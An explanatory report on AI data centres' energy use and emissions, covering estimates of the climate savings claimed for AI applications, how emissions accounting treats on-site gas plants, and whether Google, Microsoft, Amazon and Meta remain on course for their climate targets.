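A data centre with no grid connection could run mostly on its own solar farm and batteries and burn gas only in cloudy weeks. In December 2024, Hausfather and colleagues at the companies Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids estimated that a system that got 90% of its electricity from solar would cost about $109 per MWh, compared with $86 for large off-grid gas turbines.

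For the 100 MW site, the extra $23 per MWh comes to about $20 million a year, or 2% of the revenue that Cleanview's estimate implies. Emissions would fall from about 618,000 tonnes of CO2e a year to 62,000, at a cost of roughly $36 per tonne avoided.

Both prices have probably changed since 2024, now that most solar tax credits have ended and gas turbines cost more. The IEA now puts on-site gas power at $180 to $220 per MWh for a site that must be as reliable as the grid but whose turbines are available 85% of the time. Power from more reliable turbines costs less, but the $86 figure looks low for a data centre that can't tolerate power cuts.

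Land is the main obstacle. If a solar farm averages 25% of its maximum output, the 100 MW site needs at least 400 MW of panels, which would cover about 10 square kilometres. A 1 GW campus would need about 100 square kilometres, which is feasible in the deserts of the American Southwest but not in Northern Virginia. The site also needs enough gas generators to carry its full load, so this design saves fuel but does little to ease the turbine shortage.

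### The savings claimed for AI applications

AI could also make other parts of the economy cleaner, and some uses are already running. The IEA reports that AI manages heating and cooling equipment in 250,000 European buildings, which lets grid operators reduce demand by up to 2 GW when supplies are short. In Chile, a forecasting model up to 15% more accurate than earlier ones helps the grid use more wind power.

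The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that if existing AI applications spread across whole sectors, they could save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) of energy a year by 2035. That is about 3,750 TWh, roughly what Indonesia uses in a year and 3% of what the world uses. Industry would account for about 8 EJ of the savings. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) put the emissions savings from wide adoption at about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, four times the 350 million tonnes the agency now expects from data centres' electricity.

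The estimate assumes that the rest of each sector can match the savings measured in individual projects. The agency says that most successes so far are individual cases. Energy companies most often name a lack of digital skills as the main barrier. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, which supply the data that many AI applications need. Software that removes the need for a new power line can also reduce a utility's guaranteed return.

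Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, reached a higher figure from just three sectors. They estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2e a year by 2035, compared with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes from all data centres.

| Sector | Main assumption about what AI does | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more electricity | 1.8 |
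| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins take 18 to 50% of the market instead of 8 to 14% | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | People share more trips, and electric vehicles' market share rises by 25 to 28 percentage points | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The researchers rated how attractive, affordable and accessible each clean product would be with and without AI, then used a curve based on how past technologies spread to estimate its market share. The ratings are judgements, and they matter most for food. The high case assumes that AI helps make alternative proteins as cheap as meat and dairy in every category. In that case, food accounts for more than half of the total saving.

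The power estimate also looks optimistic. Better forecasting lets a grid waste less wind and solar power and keep fewer fossil fuel plants on standby, but it doesn't increase the wind or sunlight available. A grid that wastes 5% of its wind and solar power can gain only about 5% more by wasting none. If the extra electricity replaced coal power that emits 900 kg per MWh, saving 1.8 billion tonnes would take 2,000 TWh a year, about four times what all data centres used in 2025.

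Stern and colleagues chose assumptions about data centres that were more likely to overstate emissions than understate them. They assumed that each type of power plant would emit as much in 2035 as in 2022, and their highest case for data centre emissions is more than four times the IEA's current projection. Their comparison therefore depends on the size and likelihood of the savings from AI, not on a low estimate of its emissions.

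### Checking the claims

Stern and colleagues criticised two earlier estimates. Google and the consultancy BCG had claimed that AI could cut emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, and Microsoft and the consultancy PwC had claimed 1.5 to 4%. Neither study went through peer review or disclosed its full method, and AI suppliers backed both. Stern's own paper passed peer review, but its data are not public. The consultancy Systemiq, where several of the researchers work, holds them.

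The energy analyst Ketan Joshi checked 154 claims about AI's climate benefits in a February 2026 report for a group of environmental organisations. Only about a quarter cited academic research, and more than a third cited no evidence. Joshi traced the claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% to a 2021 BCG blog post, which based it on the firm's experience with clients. He found no example of a chatbot or similar consumer tool producing a large, verified cut in emissions. Most of the well-supported savings came from older kinds of machine learning.

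The IEA's description of the technology matches Joshi's on this point. Many commercial AI tools for the energy sector use classical machine learning, and specialised models typically need many orders of magnitude less energy than the large general models that drive data centre growth. The two kinds of AI aren't wholly separate, because techniques developed for chatbots have improved models in materials science. General models may also become more useful for energy research as they improve, and estimates based on existing applications leave out this possibility.

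### Rebound

Rebound effects, including the Jevons paradox, could also shrink or reverse the savings from AI applications. If AI cuts the energy a car uses per kilometre by 10% and people drive 10% further, energy use falls by only 1%. If they drive 12% further, it rises slightly. The IEA warns that self-driving cars could draw passengers away from buses and trains. Stern and colleagues instead assume that AI will get people to share vehicles and drive less, and their estimate leaves out rebound effects.

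AI could also raise energy use by speeding up economic growth. Using economic modelling by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the IEA estimates that this growth could add 6 to 19 EJ to energy demand in 2035. Subtracting the 13.5 EJ of possible savings gives a range from a 7.5 EJ reduction in demand to a 5.5 EJ increase, before counting data centres. This range only illustrates the scale, because the IEA says its estimates differ too much in scope and certainty to combine into one net figure.

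AI also helps oil and gas companies find and produce fuel. Neither the IEA's savings estimate nor Stern's subtracts any emissions that result.

### Can the savings be set against data centre emissions?

Estimates of data centres' electricity use start from equipment that companies have already shipped, while the potential savings from AI depend on thousands of other firms, governments and households changing what they do. The IEA includes data centre demand in the main scenarios of its *World Energy Outlook* but leaves the savings out.

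Even large emissions savings from AI would offset data centre emissions only if the savings depended on the data centres. On the IEA's figures, data centres would emit 350 million tonnes in 2035, so a quarter of the 1.4 billion tonnes of savings would have to depend on them to cancel that out. That may be possible if general AI models become the main way to design batteries or run factories. But a small forecasting model that helps a wind farm needs almost none of the new capacity, so its savings would still happen if most of the planned AI sites were never built.

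Turbines at a data centre emit carbon dioxide from the day they start, while most of the projected emissions savings from AI would come in the 2030s, if at all. A company could support a narrower claim about a single application by measuring how much it cut emissions compared with a similar site without it, then subtracting the emissions from the electricity the application used.

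## Are technology companies still on course for their climate targets?

Google, Microsoft and Meta set climate targets for 2030 before the AI boom, and none of the three is close to meeting them. Amazon has until 2040, but its emissions are rising too. None of the four has dropped its target, though Meta said in November 2026 that it was reconsidering the date.

### What the companies report

Google, Amazon and Meta aim for net zero. Microsoft aims to be "carbon negative", meaning it would remove more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits. The totals below include suppliers' emissions. Google's figures come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* and Microsoft's from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Amazon's come mostly from its sustainability report, and Meta's from Clancy's *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (2026). The location-based totals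 for Google, Microsoft and Amazon are sums of figures the companies publish separately.

| Company | Target | Base year | Market-based total, million tonnes CO2e | Location-based total, million tonnes CO2e | Rise in latest year | Rise since base year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Net zero by 2030, including halving its emissions | 2019 | 18.8 | 31.2 | 18% | 81% |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | 2020 | 21.1 | 30.4 | 27% | 62% |
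| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 2019 | 80.9 | about 99 | 16% | 58% |
| Meta | Net zero in 2030 | 2021 | 11.9 | 21.7 | 45% | Supply chain emissions more than doubled |

Microsoft's figures are for the year to June 2025, and the others are for calendar 2025. News reports usually give Microsoft's latest rise as 25% because they use the company's own criteria, which deduct items such as certificates for cleaner aviation fuel. Google's percentages come from the company and cover the emissions that count towards its target.

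Google's emissions have risen 81% from their 2019 level, so to reach half that level it would have to cut them by 72% in five years, or about 23% a year. Meta's supporting goals for the end of 2031 are to cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% from the 2021 level and keep Scope 3 emissions at or below their 2021 level. To meet the Scope 3 goal, it would now have to cut those emissions by about half.

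Google says its 2025 footprint would have been five times larger without its efforts to cut emissions, ESG Dive reports. Its clean power contracts account for only about 12 million tonnes of that difference, the gap between its emissions totals with and without those contracts. Most of the claimed saving must therefore come from comparisons with less efficient chips, buildings and suppliers that Google might have used.

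Scope 3 emissions make up about 85% of the market-based totals at Google and Microsoft. Much of this comes from making servers, steel and concrete, and contracts for clean electricity do not reduce the emissions from concrete. Microsoft's emissions from capital goods, which include its new data centres and the equipment in them, rose 44% in a year to 9 million tonnes.

### Why the two totals differ

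The market-based totals are lower because they credit the clean power each company has bought. In North America, where Microsoft has many clean power contracts, its purchased electricity caused 6.3 million tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and 1,232 tonnes by the market-based one. Google's gap is much smaller in Asia Pacific, with 2.2 million tonnes by the location-based method and 1.9 million by the market-based one, because it has found clean power harder to buy there.

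The accounting method also changes electricity's apparent share of a company's emissions. Amazon says purchased electricity makes up 5% of its footprint, or about 4 million tonnes. Its location-based figure is 21.8 million tonnes, which would be 22% of the resulting larger footprint.

Microsoft's latest accounts show how much the market-based figure depends on what a company chooses to count. An energy attribute certificate records that a renewable plant generated one megawatt-hour, and the plant's owner can sell the certificate separately from the power. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft struggles to fulfill its 2030 sustainability promise amid carbon-heavy AI expansions* reports that Microsoft used to buy certificates on short contracts, which lowered its reported footprint without necessarily adding clean power to any grid. Microsoft stopped buying these short-contract certificates in February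 2025 and left them out of that year's accounts.

Microsoft's market-based emissions from electricity then rose more than tenfold, from 0.26 million to 2.7 million tonnes, while its location-based emissions rose by 21%. If its Scope 1 and 2 emissions had stayed flat, its total would have risen by 12% instead of 27%. Part of the increase therefore reflects stricter accounting, and a rival that still relies on such certificates would report lower emissions for the same electricity.

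In the notes to its accounts, Google acknowledges another weakness, which is that outside Europe nobody publishes complete grid averages that leave out the clean power other customers have already claimed. If Google has a contract for a wind farm's output, a nearby factory that uses the ordinary grid average also takes credit for some of that wind power.

### Who counts an on-site gas plant?

If the 100 MW example site ran all year on a simple-cycle gas plant, the plant would emit about 510,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The table shows how the AI company using the site would report these emissions, depending on who runs the plant. The landlord's row follows Google's method and assumes that cooling and other overhead add a fifth to the servers' electricity use.

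| Who runs the plant | What the AI company reports | Who reports 510,000 tonnes as Scope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Scope 1: 510,000 tonnes | The AI company |
| An energy company that sells it power on site | Scope 2: 510,000 tonnes | The energy company |
| The landlord of a data centre where it rents space | Scope 2: 425,000 tonnes for its servers; Scope 3: 85,000 tonnes for overhead | The landlord |
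| A cloud company that rents it computing | Scope 3: an estimate of its share | The cloud company |
| A utility that sends the power through the grid | Scope 2: 350,000 tonnes location-based on a grid at 400 kg per MWh; zero market-based with enough clean power contracts | The utility |

Leaks from the gas supply would add about 127,000 tonnes of CO2e a year. An AI company reports these emissions in Scope 3 whether it burns the gas itself or buys the power.

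Who runs a gas plant affects a technology company's reported emissions, because clean power certificates can reduce market-based Scope 2 emissions but not Scope 1. A company that runs its own turbines has to report all their emissions under Scope 1. If it buys the same power from a neighbouring energy company, it may be able to use certificates to reduce the emissions it reports. Google reported 86,100 tonnes of Scope 1 emissions in 2025. If it ran the gas plant planned for its Goodnight campus in Texas, which could emit up to 4.7 million tonnes a year, that figure could grow more than fiftyfold. If its partner Crusoe ran the plant, Google's Scope 1 figure would not change.

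Emissions are hardest to trace when a company rents computing, because customers often estimate them from what they pay. For many goods and services, Google multiplies its spending by an average emission rate for the industry. Only about 2% of its emissions in that category are based on data from its suppliers. A customer that used this method for rented computing would report the same emissions at the same price, whether the servers ran on gas or wind.

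When AI developers rent computing, the resulting emissions can appear in both their own accounts and their suppliers'. Amazon names Anthropic and OpenAI among its customers, so its accounts already include some of the emissions from their models. Emissions from the turbines that xAI runs at Southaven count as its direct emissions (Scope 1), and Anthropic, which rents computing from xAI, would count its share as indirect emissions (Scope 3). At the Stargate campus in Abilene, emissions from the turbines could fall in Crusoe's Scope 1 and in the Scope 3 of Oracle or OpenAI. Adding up these companies' totals would therefore count some emissions two or three times.

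### The two West Texas plants

Gas plants planned for Amazon and Microsoft in West Texas could together emit up to 45 million tonnes of CO2e a year, according to regulatory filings that Day and Chediak cite. The permit for Amazon's plant, GW Ranch, allows about 30 million tonnes, which leaves about 15 million for the plant Chevron is building for Microsoft. The companies' 2025 emissions totals don't include either plant.

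| | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Plant's yearly limit, million tonnes | about 30 | about 15 |
| Company's market-based total, million tonnes | 80.9 | 21.1 |
| Plant as a share of that total | 37% | 71% |
| Share if the plant emits half its limit | 19% | 36% |

The plants would probably emit less than their limits, but even at half those limits they would increase each company's footprint by more than it grew in most recent years.

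If Amazon runs GW Ranch itself, the plant's emissions will count as Scope 1. Amazon's direct operations, mostly deliveries, now emit about 15 million tonnes a year, and the plant would triple that total if it ran at its limit. If Chevron runs the other plant and sells Microsoft the power, Microsoft will report the emissions as Scope 2, and its location-based figure of 12 million tonnes would more than double.

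Spokespeople for Amazon and Microsoft told Day and Chediak that their climate goals had not changed. Amazon also said it was considering solar power and batteries at its site. Amazon's answer is easier to reconcile with its plans because its deadline is 2040, but a plant that runs for 25 years would still be burning gas then. Microsoft's deadline is 2030, so it would need to remove the plant's emissions from the air almost as soon as the plant reached full output.

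Most of Meta's gas power is also still to come. Entergy, Meta's utility in Louisiana, is pursuing seven gas units totalling more than 5,200 MW to serve the company's data centres (Harder, 2026, *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*). If these are combined-cycle units running at an average of 57% of maximum output, they will emit about 10 million tonnes a year, nearly as much as Meta's market-based total. But Entergy will own the units, so their emissions will count as Entergy's Scope 1, and Meta can still report close to zero for the power if it buys enough clean energy elsewhere.

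Diesel adds little to the emissions in these accounts. Microsoft used 253,000 MWh of diesel and similar fuel in its 2025 financial year, 51% more than the year before. Even if backup generators burned all of it, they would have released about 64,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.3% of the company's footprint.

### Revising the rule for purchased electricity

When the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's board sent back the hourly matching proposal in July 2026, the organisation planned a second public consultation for later in the year and expected to publish the new standard in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026). Companies will therefore probably report emissions under the present rules for at least another year or two.

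Of the four companies, Google most clearly supports tracking power by the hour. It is expanding its use of certificates that record when a plant generated the power, Stauffer explains on the company's blog (*A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*, 2026). In June, Climate Group, a nonprofit that works with businesses, started a coalition to promote carbon-free power around the clock (BusinessGreen, *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition*, 2026).

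Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute, a research group that rates corporate climate plans, says Amazon has used its influence "to advocate for looser emissions accounting rules". *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026) quotes this criticism but includes no detailed reply from Amazon.

Companies may also have to publish hourly figures sooner because of the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the SBTi will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour. By that measure, the 100 MW site that bought its power from a solar farm and had no battery would be only about 33% matched.

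A strict hourly rule would move each company's market-based total towards its location-based one. For Google, the largest possible increase is 12.3 million tonnes, or 65% of its present total. The actual increase would be smaller, because some of Google's clean power matches its electricity use by hour and place.

### Targets that companies are changing

Meta has gone furthest in questioning its own target. Its executives wrote in November 2026 that they were "re-evaluating our timelines, sequencing and interim milestones", including the 2030 date. They said they had expected steady growth and falling clean energy costs, but AI had grown faster than planned, and slow permits and grid connections had delayed clean power. They did not say when they would decide.

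Amazon promised to match all its electricity use with renewable energy by 2025 and says it has done so since 2023. It has replaced that target with a goal to cut the emissions from each unit of electricity it uses by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Writing for the company in *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*, Hurst (2026) argues that this measure shows whether its power is getting cleaner "however much we grow".

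Even if Amazon meets this goal, its emissions from electricity will rise if it uses more than 2.9 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2019. Amazon has not published the 2019 figure, so outsiders can't yet tell how far it has to go. The company's total emissions rose by 58% between 2019 and 2025, even though its emissions per dollar of revenue fell by 38%, because its revenue grew by 156%.

Microsoft and Google have kept their target dates but become less confident of meeting them. Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's sustainability chief, declined to say directly whether the company was on track, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026), though Tom's Hardware reports that she considers the 2030 target feasible. Google wrote in its 2026 environmental report that reaching its climate "moonshot" was "getting harder" (ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions,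 But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*). A company can keep a target after its building plans have made it unrealistic, so emissions over the next few years will be better evidence than these statements.

### Buying carbon removal to close the gap

Companies offset their remaining emissions by paying suppliers to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The suppliers may plant or manage forests, spread crushed rock that absorbs the gas, or build machines that capture it. Removal matters most to Microsoft, which cannot meet its goal of becoming carbon negative without it.

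Microsoft added 29 carbon removal projects in 2025 and expects them to remove more than 45 million tonnes over the next three decades, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals*. Spread evenly, that is about 1.5 million tonnes a year, or 7% of Microsoft's current emissions. Its earlier purchases add to this, but if its emissions stayed at today's level, it would need more than 21 million tonnes of removal in 2030 alone.

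Meta's purchases are smaller. Meta says one deal for forest projects will supply 676,000 credits through 2035. At one tonne per credit, the whole deal would cover about three weeks of the company's 2025 emissions. Fire or logging can also release the carbon stored in a forest. Harder reports that Meta wants to offset some of the methane from its gas supply by paying for cleaner gas production elsewhere, which would prevent emissions but not remove any from the air.

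New gas plants make the gap much harder to close with carbon removal. If Chevron's plant for Microsoft emitted its limit of about 15 million tonnes a year, three years of its emissions would cancel out the 45 million tonnes from all 29 removal projects.
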